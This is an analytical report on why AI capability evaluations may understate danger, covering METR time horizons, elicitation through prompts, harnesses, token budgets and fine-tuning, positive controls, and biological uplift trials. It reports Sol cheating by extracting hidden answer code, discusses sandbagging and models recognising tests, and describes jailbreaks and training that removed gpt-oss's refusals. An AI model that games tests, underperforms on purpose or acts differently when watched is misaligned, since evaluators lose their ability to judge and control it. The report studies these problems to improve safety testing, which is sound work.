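METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete. METR pays skilled people to attempt most of the tasks and records how long they take. It then runs the model on the same tasks, fits a curve of success against human time, and finds the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours has an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours, however long the model itself takes.

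METR can estimate the curve well only where it has enough tasks. The suite that METR (2026) introduced in January had 228 tasks, of which 31 would take a person at least eight hours and only five at least 16 hours. In its progress report for February, METR (2026) called the suite "now nearly saturated", meaning the strongest models could already do most of it. In May it added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Near this limit, a new model can appear no more capable than an old one because too few tasks are hard enough to separate them.

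METR ran into this problem with Sol, and cheating made it worse. METR detected cheating at a higher rate in Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. Sol's estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR scored such attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
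|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

Counting the attempts as failures may understate Sol's ability, since it might have solved some of the tasks honestly. Counting them as successes credits it with work it did not do. Excluding them left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks. METR did not consider any of the three values robust.

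METR still believed that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. Both are relevant evidence, but the long-term trend can't show whether a particular model departs from it, and the scores came from the company that made Sol.

Even without cheating, the exact horizons depend on choices in the analysis. METR (2026) reported in March that correcting a modelling mistake had lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on older ones. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that the horizons would move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times behind them were wrong by as much as people typically differ from each other. The horizons' doubling time changed by less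 than 10% in every version of the analysis. The estimates therefore show how fast models are improving more clearly than how capable any one model is, but reassurance about a new model depends on knowing how capable it is.

Hours can also be a misleading unit. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks and found that difficulty for the systems hardly changed between tasks that take people two minutes and tasks that take them 30. Extending a system's horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

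Other test suites have reached their limits too. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* covers problems that a model must answer without first writing out its reasoning. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra nearly saturated the set, so the testers could only place its time horizon roughly between eight minutes and an hour.

METR has since added harder tasks. On 20 November, it published newer results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, describes some additional tasks that would take people far longer and others that are more open-ended. In one new task, models designed AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical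 arguments and did worse than people. These additions fill two gaps in the original suite, whose tasks were shorter and easy for a program to mark.

Gaps in coverage can also make a model look more capable than it is. METR warns that its tasks are cleaner than most real work, where success is harder to define and often depends on other people. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data published by OpenAI and Google, that the tasks models can handle in real research are much shorter than the benchmarks suggest. Results in one field also may not carry over to another. METR (2026) reported in January that time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve using a computer by sight than for software tasks. If that ratio still held, a model with a ten-hour horizon in software would have a horizon of six to 15 minutes on those visual tasks.

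These findings are somewhat reassuring, because a long criminal project is also messy. But a model that does poorly on messy work on average could still help attackers who give it only the parts it does well and do the rest themselves.

### Which version did they test?

The Mythos 5.2 that METR tested differed from the one Anthropic released, and this kind of mismatch had happened before. In December 2024 Mowshowitz complained that OpenAI's system card for o1 largely described versions other than the one it released. Results from an earlier version are still useful if the two versions are similar, but readers have to assume that later training didn't add dangerous abilities or weaken the model's refusals.

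Some recent reports are more specific about which version of a model was tested. METR wrote that OpenAI had given it access to Sol's final checkpoint (the saved state of the model at the end of training) and to a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual restrictions. In its list of time horizons, METR labels one entry "Claude Mythos Preview (early)". Anthropic said that Opus 5.5's poor refusal results came from tests without the production safeguards.

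Testing the unrestricted, or "railfree", version shows what the model can do when it doesn't refuse, while testing the final version shows what ordinary users would get. Readers need to know which version produced each result. METR's summary gives three time horizons for Sol without stating whether they came from the final version or the railfree one.

### Can tests establish an upper limit?

Barnett and Thiergart think tests can set a lower limit on what a model can do but not an upper one. Later training or tools may improve its performance, and even without them, testers have no principled way to tell when they have seen its best. Barnett and Thiergart think the problem is worse for a model that acts on its own. For misuse, testers need to consider only what people could get the model to do, but a model with aims of its own might use abilities that no tester had managed to bring out.

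Wu and colleagues seem to contradict this. They prove that, under certain conditions, a limited number of tests can establish a model's average performance in every setting in a family, within a chosen margin of error. The obvious method is to test each setting separately, which takes at least 50 times as many tests for 50 settings as for one. No other method does substantially better if the settings have nothing in common, but if they overlap, testers can draw one shared sample and reweight it. To estimate performance in a particular setting, they count a result double if that request is twice as common there as in the shared sample.

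The saving depends on how much the settings differ from the shared sample. Wu and colleagues measure this with the χ² divergence, where p(z) is how common request z is in a setting and q(z) is how common it is in the shared sample:

χ² = Σ q(z) × (p(z)/q(z) − 1)²

V is the largest divergence of any setting from the best shared sample. The number of tests needed grows roughly in proportion to 1 + V and with the logarithm of the number of settings.

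Suppose users in two countries send the same two kinds of request, about computers and about chemistry, but 60% of requests are about computers in one country and 40% in the other. With a shared sample split evenly between the two subjects, V is 0.04, so reweighting adds only about 4% to the number of tests, before the logarithmic factor. If 50 settings have no requests in common, V is 49 and the shared sample doesn't reduce the number of tests. Like k in the earlier inequality, the overlap is the assumption that lets testers apply results from one set of inputs to another.

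The two papers mostly do not conflict, because they make different assumptions. Wu and colleagues assume that the testers know the whole family of settings in advance and that the model does not change. Barnett and Thiergart are concerned with attackers who retrain the model or give it better tools, and with threats that nobody has listed. Barnett and Thiergart accept the simplest case of what Wu and colleagues prove, which is that a model that correctly answers 60% of the questions in a standard cybersecurity test will probably do about as well on other questions from the same set.

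The two papers conflict only if "no upper limits" includes limits on a fixed model's average performance, with fixed tools, on a known kind of task, because testers can establish those limits. The papers agree about guarantees covering every input, which Wu and colleagues' negative result rules out in general.

Testers can sometimes give a guarantee about every input if they know enough about how a system works. In Wu and colleagues' example, a program checks whether an odd or even number of certain switches are on, but the testers do not know which switches it counts. If it counts the wrong ones, its answer is wrong for exactly half of all inputs, so ten random tests would miss the mistake only about one time in 1,000. A language model's mistakes may instead be confined to a few unusual inputs. Wu and colleagues expect their negative result to extend to neural networks, but they have not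 proved that it does.

### When the most severe tests are missing

If tests give only a lower limit, it matters how far that limit is likely to be below the truth. Paolo Bova and colleagues offer a way to calculate this in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*. They place danger on a scale from 0 to 10 and assume that testers report the highest level they detect. They also assume that tests never give false alarms. If a model's true level is Y, the probability that the testers' estimate is no higher than y is:

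P(estimate ≤ y) = exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral from y to Y

Here r(u) is the detection rate at danger level u. If the rate is constant, the integral is the rate times the distance between the two levels. At a constant rate of 0.5, the chance that a model at level 10 gets an estimate below a threshold of 5 is exp(−0.5 × 5), or about 8%.

Bova and colleagues then suppose that the detection rate drops to 0.1 above level 6, perhaps because testers could not afford to build tests for more severe dangers. The integral becomes 0.5 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 0.9, and the chance of missing the threshold rises to 41%. The table shows the formula's results for a model at level 10, both in that case and with tests that have four times the detection rate.

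| Detection rate up to level 6 | Detection rate above level 6 | Chance of missing a threshold at 5 | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | Less than 0.1% | 9.5 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 9% | 6.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 8% | 8.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 41% | 5.4 |

If the threshold is in the poorly tested range, strong tests below that range don't change the chance of missing it. With a threshold at 8, that chance is 82% in both cases with the gap.

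A gap in the tests at the severe end also hides differences between models. With the stronger tests, a model at level 6 gets an average estimate of 5.5, and a model at level 10 gets 6.4. A developer could release a model four points more dangerous than its predecessor, measure an increase of less than one point, and honestly report only a modest change.

The numbers are illustrative and do not come from real tests. Bova and colleagues also put all danger on a single scale, so the calculation does not cover gaps such as an untested language. To use it, testers would need to know how often they detect dangers more severe than any they have yet seen. Barnett and Thiergart think that something close to this is unknowable. But whatever the exact numbers, a missing test can only lower the estimate, never raise it, as long as there are no false alarms.

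Moving all the effort to the severe end does not solve the problem. If the detection rate were 0.1 up to level 6 and 2 above it, the average estimate for a model at level 5 would be only about 1. Testers would see little sign of danger until models had passed the threshold.

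## How hard did the testers try?

A finding that a model is no more dangerous is weak evidence if real users could get more out of the model than the testers did. On 3 September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on a set of puzzle games with one piece of test software and 99.9% with another. In other tests, extra effort has made almost no difference. Readers therefore need to know what the testers tried and whether scores were still rising when testing stopped.

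The main elicitation methods, roughly from cheapest to most expensive, are better prompts, repeated attempts, better supporting software, larger computing budgets and further training.

### Prompts and repeated attempts

Better prompts can reveal an ability hidden behind a refusal. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) compared several models on questions about biological threats, and some of the models refused to answer. The researchers, who worked at OpenAI, used jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat a model's safety training) and also repeated the questions and discarded the refusals. Otherwise they would have mistaken a refusal to answer for a lack of knowledge.

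Rewording prompts may help less when a model already complies with requests. In an early experiment with agents built on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, METR (2024) combined reworded prompts, better tools and extra computation. Together, these changes raised performance by less than the 26 percentage points that OpenAI's later training of GPT-4 had added on the same tasks. Outside testers who can change only the prompts and tools may therefore miss much of what the developer could add.

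A model that usually fails at a task may succeed if it can try repeatedly. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts is 64%. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of repeated attempts on six models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The researchers, mostly from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), let each model submit up to 999 answers to a task. This raised scores on all five benchmarks by between 6 and 17 percentage points compared with the first answer alone.

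The gain from repeated attempts can depend on whether the model learns that an answer was wrong. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions from many fields, repeated answers added 25 points when the software gave the model feedback on whether each one was correct, and 9 points when it did not. The researchers also counted a task as solved if any answer was right, but a user who can't recognise the right answer benefits less. Someone breaking into a computer usually knows at once whether an attempt has worked, whereas someone following bad laboratory advice may not find out for weeks.

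Attackers must also be able to tolerate failed attempts. Wallace and colleagues estimated that OpenAI's gpt-oss model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional-level hacking challenges in a set. They thought a well-funded group might be able to make that many attempts while privately searching published code for flaws, but that needing so many would probably deter anyone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

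### Supporting software

The puzzle games that Astra played come from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which a model has to work out the rules of unfamiliar games without instructions. It does not test for danger, but it shows how much the software around a model can affect its results. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, tested Astra with two software setups. The standard one carries forward only the notes the model selects. The other uses OpenAI's context management, which preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and summarises long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results at different reasoning settings.

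| Reasoning setting | Standard software | OpenAI's context management |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did better with OpenAI's context management and no extra reasoning than with the standard software and maximum reasoning. At the maximum setting, the run cost about $17,000 with OpenAI's context management, compared with $26,000 with the standard software.

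OpenAI had found a similar effect in an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when the software kept the model's reasoning and summarised old moves instead of deleting them. OpenAI has an interest in high scores, but ARC Prize's later tests of Astra support its explanation.

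ARC Prize uses the standard software to compare models from different companies under the same conditions. For a claim about danger, the higher score is more relevant, because users can use the developer's features too. Comparing a score from one kind of software with a score from the other is misleading. Many news reports set Astra's 99.9% against 7.8% for Sol, but TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's score came from the standard software. Astra scored 62.7% with that software.

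The same mistake could make a new model look safer than its predecessor. Astra scored 17.5% at the low setting with the standard software, less than half of the 38.3% that Sol scored with OpenAI's settings. The comparison is rough because the two models played different sets of games, but anyone who relied on it would think Astra was the weaker model.

Software made for a particular model is not always better than general-purpose software. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (METR, 2026) compared METR's general-purpose software with the specialised coding software that Anthropic and OpenAI supply for their models. Neither Claude Opus 4.5 nor GPT-5 had a longer time horizon with its own company's software than with METR's.

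Testers can also read through failed attempts to see what went wrong. METR calls a failure spurious if it comes from an avoidable problem rather than a real limit in the model. METR (2024) advises testers to find and fix the most important causes of failure on a set of practice tasks before they run the final test. After a reasonable effort to do this, they may treat failures in the final test as real.

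The effect of avoidable failures varies. METR estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5, and leaving out spurious failures would have raised it to 2 hours 41 minutes. METR could not confidently set an upper limit on the abilities of OpenAI's o1 models in the time it had in 2024. Small changes to the software had improved their performance substantially, and many of the remaining failures still looked fixable.

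Researchers have tried to put such improvements on a common scale. *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements* explains one, the "compute-equivalent gain", which is how many times more computing power a developer would need in training to get the same improvement. A 2023 study by Davidson and colleagues, as summarised by Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, found gains of 10 to 100 times for some techniques. One way of organising a model's search for a solution had a gain of about 10 times. These figures describe older models and should not be applied to current ones.

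### Larger computing budgets

Testers usually limit how much text a model may read and write during a task. They count the text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. When a model reaches the limit, the testers record a failure, even if it was about to succeed.

McFadyen and colleagues compared scores at the budgets evaluators commonly use with scores at much larger budgets. The gains below are averages across the six models.

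| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

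The gains on the first two benchmarks varied widely between models, and the researchers used only 12 FrontierMath problems. The two software benchmarks show little gain partly because evaluators already give models many tokens for them. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on those two benchmarks by about 25%. On HealthBench, however, hundreds of times more tokens made almost no difference. AISI thinks extra computation helps most when a model can check its own work, for instance by running a program or testing an attack.

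That makes small testing budgets especially likely to mislead in cybersecurity. AISI and the security company Irregular gave recent models much larger token budgets than usual. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that the models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. An attempt at the higher limit cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. A full evaluation costs far more because it includes many tasks and several attempts at each, but an attacker may need only one success.

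AISI also estimated that the best models' 80% time horizon on cyber tasks was about two hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. In a separate study of two simulated networks, AISI found that going from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and that the operator needed no particular technical skill to get this gain.

Longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed token budget cuts off the longest ones first. AISI estimates that a model needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person about a minute, millions for an hour-long task, and billions for a week of work. An expert would need about 20 hours to break into one of AISI's simulated networks, and no model managed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

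A fixed budget can also hide the difference between an old model and a new one, because newer models tend to make better use of extra tokens. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models in McFadyen and colleagues' study stopped improving early, while later ones generally kept improving as the budget grew. AISI's estimate of the rate of progress in cyber abilities over the past year was about 60% higher at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. A new model could therefore look no more dangerous than an older one at a small budget, even if it is more dangerous at a larger one.

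AISI still uses the lower limit, 2.5 million tokens, for some purposes. In May 2026, it explained that without this limit, models would succeed so often on its shorter cyber tasks that it could not calculate their time horizons. The limit keeps the models comparable, but AISI acknowledges that the limit leads it to understate what they can do.

One way to check whether a budget was large enough is to see if the score was still rising at the end. McFadyen and colleagues measure the slope over the last doubling of the budget:

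slope = (score at the limit − score at half the limit) / log₁₀(2)

The slope is the number of percentage points that a tenfold larger budget would add if the trend continued. If a model scores 60% at 25 million tokens and 63% at 50 million, the slope is 3 / 0.301, or about 10 points. McFadyen and colleagues treat a slope below one point as weak growth. On AISI's set of short cyber tasks, all ten models still had slopes above one point at 50 million tokens.

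A flat curve is better evidence of a limit, but curves flatten for different reasons. On one simulated network, the oldest and newest models both stopped improving before the budget ran out. The oldest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, seems to have been unable to go further, whereas the newest, Claude Mythos Preview, had already completed most of the steps. A curve can also flatten because the software stops the model from using the extra tokens well.

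Larger budgets do have diminishing returns. On AISI's cyber tasks, each doubling of the budget adds roughly the same number of percentage points, so each further gain takes twice as large an increase as the one before. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* finds that performance eventually levels off in every period it examines. It estimates that a model trained with a tenth of the compute needs about 25 times as much computation to run if it is to reach the same performance. An attacker with a weak model therefore cannot easily make up the difference by running it for longer.

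### Training a model to be as dangerous as possible

Further training, or fine-tuning, can remove a model's refusals and improve its skill at a particular task. This matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain. Before OpenAI released two such models in August 2025, Wallace and colleagues tried to make the larger one, gpt-oss-120b, as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity.

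The testers imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good data and several million dollars' worth of computing time, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and training rewards the better attempts. First they rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests, which cut its refusals to nearly zero with little loss of ability. For biology, they trained it to use a web browser and answer specialist questions. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 hacking challenges.

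The researchers mainly compared gpt-oss with o3, an older OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below "High" capability, the level at which its rules require stronger safeguards. In biology, a model reaches High if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The researchers also compared gpt-oss with three open-weight models from other developers, DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3.

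In biology, the training made a large difference on some tests. The released version of gpt-oss scored zero on one set of biological threat questions because it refused to answer. After the training, it scored above the human expert level of about 20%. It still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and did worse than o3 on the rest. On four tests by SecureBio, an outside organisation, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

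In cybersecurity, the training raised scores on professional-level challenges slightly, but by no more than chance could explain. Other methods, such as having the model choose the best of several possible next steps, added at most four points. The model had not refused these tasks before the training, and most of its failures were general ones, such as managing time badly or giving up too soon. In the simulated networks, every model scored zero unless it received hints, so those tests could not show which was more capable.

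OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) records that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the model had not reached High in either field, even after this training. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological risk beyond that of existing open-weight models.

The study is much stronger evidence than a test of the released version alone, but its comparison of gpt-oss with rival open models is more secure than its conclusion that gpt-oss was below High. Wallace and colleagues did not retrain the rival models, so those models probably had more ability than the tests showed, which would make gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was. But if the researchers also failed to bring out gpt-oss's full ability, they could have wrongly placed it below High. They acknowledged that their training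 data were limited and their software was simple, and that an attacker might gain more by training the model on the biological material OpenAI had filtered out.

### Does the method find an ability that is there?

Laboratories that test for a virus also run a positive control, a sample known to contain it. If that sample comes back negative, nobody trusts the other negatives. AI testers can do the same by applying their method to a model they know has the dangerous ability and recording how often they detect it. Kaur argues that nobody can weigh a null result without this detection rate, and adds that AI laboratories routinely build suitable models but almost never report the rate.

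Testers also need to know how often the method would succeed against an acceptable model. Let q₁ be the success rate against dangerous models and q₀ the rate against acceptable ones. The evidence from one failed campaign, in bits, is:

evidence = |log₂[(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)]|

Each bit of evidence from a failure halves the odds of danger. Kaur imagines a campaign that would succeed 90% of the time if the pathogen or model were dangerous and 10% of the time if it were not. One failure cuts the odds of danger to a ninth, which is 3.17 bits. If the second rate is 85% instead, a failure provides only 0.58 bits, and even five failures provide less evidence than one failure of Kaur's campaign. If both rates are 90%, a failure provides no evidence.

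These rates are illustrative, and real ones would be uncertain. Suppose testers run their method ten times on the positive control and find the ability nine times. The 95% confidence interval for the detection rate runs from about 56% to nearly 100%. At the lower end, a failed campaign would provide only about one bit of evidence, so it would roughly halve the odds of danger instead of cutting them to a ninth.

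A positive control is informative only if the method would work as well on the new model as it did on the control. Evaluation awareness can break that assumption, because a model that recognises the test may behave differently. Suppose a method finds a dangerous ability in 90% of attempts on the control, but would find it in only 30% of attempts on a new model that has the ability and recognises the test. If the method never finds the ability in a model that lacks it, one failed attempt cuts the odds that the new model is dangerous by 30%. Testers who used the control's rate would greatly overestimate their evidence, because they would calculate a 90% cut.

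### Abilities that a model holds back

A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that further training should usually reveal the hidden ability if it rewards good performance and the model underperforms on the training tasks as well as on the final test. Underperforming lowers the reward, so training tends to remove that behaviour.

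Both conditions can fail. Suppose testers have ten dangerous tasks, train the model on five and test it on the other five. If the model holds back on only one of the ten, and that task is in the test group, the training may not change this behaviour. Training also cannot reward a good performance that human graders don't recognise, which could become a problem if models surpass people at the task.

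In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt and colleagues tested ways to recover hidden abilities in AI models. They trained models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password, then tried to recover the ability without the password. Training on a few good examples was often enough. Because the researchers knew what each model could do with the password, they could check whether they had recovered the full ability.

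Redwood Research considers such experiments useful but limited. The researchers built in the underperformance, and a model that came to hold back in some other way might respond differently. The experiments also cannot test for abilities the researchers don't already know about. Redwood Research recommends trying several kinds of hidden ability, because a method that recovers all of them is more likely to work on a new one.

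Testers can also look for signs of deliberate underperformance in the results. A score far below the trend of earlier models would be suspicious, as would failing easy tasks while solving harder ones. These checks work less well for new kinds of task, because nobody knows what score to expect. Redwood Research's author thought that models were not capable of such targeted underperformance, but that judgment concerned earlier models. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.2 said more often than its recent predecessors that it suspected it was being tested. This does not show that it held anything back, but it makes the possibility harder to dismiss for newer models.

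### Matching the people who will use the model

Testers never try everything. Redwood Research argues that they don't need to, provided they can get at least as much out of the model as the people they stand in for. If the worry is lone attackers, a team of 100 full-time specialists probably has more people and more skill than all the likely attackers combined. If that team fails to get dangerous help from a model, the attackers will probably fail too.

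The argument holds only while conditions stay the same. Software improves and computation gets cheaper, so work that only a rich organisation can afford today may later be affordable for many others. Redwood Research suggests that developers forecast how much better people will get at using the model and allow for it, and that they repeat the tests as methods improve.

Repeating the tests works best for a model that stays on the developer's own computers. If a new technique makes it dangerous, the developer can notice and restrict access. With an open-weight model, the developer can still repeat the tests but can't take back downloaded copies. Redwood Research also doubts that any test team could stand in for everyone who will work on such a model over the following years. The decision to release it therefore depends much more on a forecast of how much future methods might add. Wallace and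 colleagues showed what a skilled team could do with gpt-oss using the methods of mid-2025. To cover later years, OpenAI would also have needed such a forecast.

In its assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, METR extrapolated its time-horizon trend six months ahead, using aggressive assumptions, and concluded that further development would pose a low risk if the trend held. It could not rule out a sudden break in the trend. METR also relied partly on what OpenAI had told it about the model's expected abilities and how well the tests had brought them out.

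## Have findings of no added risk from AI models been revised?

Testers have often found more danger in a new AI model than in the one before it, but that doesn't show they were wrong about the older model. None of the best-known changes of verdict is a clear parallel to Alpha's, which would require a developer to clear a model and later tests to find that same model dangerous. The closest case is OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, but OpenAI had not cleared it.

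### Corrections, advances and changes of standard

Later data showed that the Alpha variant had been deadlier all along, so the early reassurance was wrong. The equivalent for AI is a correction, in which somebody retests the same model and finds that it can do more than the first testers thought. People also use "revision" for an advance, in which a newer model can do something that older ones could not, and for a change of standard, in which a developer changes how much proof it requires.

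A finding that a 2023 model could not help plan an attack may still be right even if a 2026 model can, because the newer model is more capable. A developer may also change its standard for adding safeguards without any new evidence. Suppose it used to add them only when tests showed danger, and now adds them unless tests rule danger out. An inconclusive result that once led to an ordinary release would now lead to a restricted one, even for the same model.

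Researchers have corrected measurements of a model's ability by giving it better tools, as Naptime did for GPT-4 Turbo, or a larger token budget, as AISI did. These experiments corrected test scores, which is different from a developer withdrawing its judgment that a model was safe.

### The first uplift studies

Uplift is how much better people do at a harmful task with a model than with the tools they already had. Two studies published in early 2024 measured it for biological weapons. Neither found statistically significant uplift or reported a confidence interval for its headline result.

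*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes an exercise at RAND, an American research organisation. Twelve teams of three played attackers in four scenarios. Each team had seven weeks to write a plan, and each member could spend up to 80 hours on it. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and the other two also had a language model from the summer of 2023. Eight specialists scored each plan from 1 to 9 for its biology and its practicality.

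Mouton and colleagues concluded that planning such an attack "lies beyond the existing capability frontier" of language models. Their study had too few teams, only twelve, to support so firm a conclusion. A simple comparison of four teams with eight would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the models had raised scores by nearly two standard deviations, almost twice the usual spread between teams. The researchers thought that differences in skill and approach between teams probably mattered much more than access to a model. They also acknowledged that they had not measured how far the models were from being useful.

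OpenAI's larger second study, *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), tested 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 people with at least one university course in biology. Half of each group had GPT-4 as well as the internet, and the biologists in that half used a version that did not refuse dangerous questions. Participants wrote answers to five tasks, one for each stage from choosing a pathogen to releasing it. GPT-4 raised the average accuracy score by 0.88 points out of 10 for the biologists and 0.25 for the other group.

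OpenAI summed this up as "at most a mild uplift", but acknowledged that a study of 100 people could detect only very large effects. With 25 people in each half of a group, a difference would have to be about 0.8 standard deviations to have an 80% chance of being detected, even before correcting for the number of comparisons. OpenAI had chosen a score of 8 out of 10 as a sign of greater concern, and on almost every task more people reached it with GPT-4 than without.

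Critics also criticized the statistics. According to Walsh (2024), their main objection was to a correction that changed what counted as a significant result. Such corrections require stronger evidence when researchers make many comparisons, which reduces false alarms but makes a real increase easier to miss. In a study of biological weapons, missing a real increase may be the worse mistake. Walsh also pointed out that OpenAI had tested access to information, not the making of a weapon, so even a clear positive result would have been only indirect evidence about attacks.

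Later work found newer models more helpful. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that in December 2025 two RAND scientists demonstrated that commercially available models could assist with the trickiest stage of assembling the genetic material of poliovirus. This is an advance rather than a reversal of RAND's 2024 conclusion, because the models were about two years newer. The demonstration also covered one stage of the work, while the earlier exercise covered a whole plan. Nothing researchers found in 2025 shows that the 2023 models were dangerous, although the 2024 studies were too weak to show that they were harmless.

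### When developers could no longer rule it out

For a while, developers could rely on an inability argument, a structured case that a model is safe because it cannot do the harmful task. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* gives the simplest version of this reasoning, which is that a model that does badly in a biology quiz is unlikely to help anyone build a weapon.

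By early 2025 that argument no longer held for the most capable models. OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialties, according to a METR (2026) commentary by one of the people behind a later trial. That year OpenAI, Anthropic and Google strengthened their safeguards because, according to Hindustan Times, they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific background to develop biological weapons. In May 2025, for instance, Anthropic applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 without having established that the model had reached the level of ability at which the company's rules require them.

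The developers' decisions reflected both better models and a change of standard. Because the models had improved, there was no longer evidence that they were unable to help. The developers acted because that evidence was missing, not because they had proof that the models could help anyone. None of them announced that an earlier model had been more dangerous than they had said.

Others thought the earlier standard had been too low. In 2024 OpenAI said its o1-preview model could not meaningfully help novices make chemical or biological weapons. The blog Planned Obsolescence, edited by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, objected that OpenAI's test results did not clearly establish this. The objection was based on the existing tests rather than a new test of o1-preview, so it could cast doubt on OpenAI's claim but not show that it was false.

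### A trial in a real laboratory

Quiz scores don't show whether a novice could use a model's knowledge in a laboratory. The largest public test of this is a randomised trial that Active Site, a non-profit in Massachusetts, ran between June and August 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, assigned 153 people with very little laboratory experience to work with either the internet alone or the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests, so a poor result could not be due to them.

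Participants had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. They received safety training and a short course in using language models, but no scientific instructions, and had to work out which materials to order. The main outcome was success in the three central tasks, which were growing cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

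| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three central tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |
| Growing cells, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (0.97–1.60) |
| Growing cells, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 (1.02–1.60) |
| A "typical" task, estimated from all five | | | 1.42 (0.74–2.62) |

The two intervals for growing cells are calculated from the published figures. The last row comes from a statistical model that Hong and colleagues chose after seeing how few people had finished. It pools the five tasks to estimate how much AI would help with another similar task, and gives an 85.5% probability that AI does help. Its interval has the same upper end as the first row's by coincidence, and the two intervals describe different things.

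The trial makes a large effect unlikely when measured in percentage points, but not when measured as a multiple of the success rate without AI. Based on the nine people who finished, the 95% interval for the difference between the groups runs from about 10 percentage points lower with AI to about 7 points higher. Biologists and skilled forecasters had predicted success rates of 27% with AI and 12% without, a 15-point increase that the trial makes very unlikely under its conditions. But a 7-point increase would still double the success rate, and the predicted ratio of a little over two to one is also inside the interval. The biologists and forecasters clearly misjudged how often novices would succeed, but it is less clear that they misjudged how much AI would multiply that rate.

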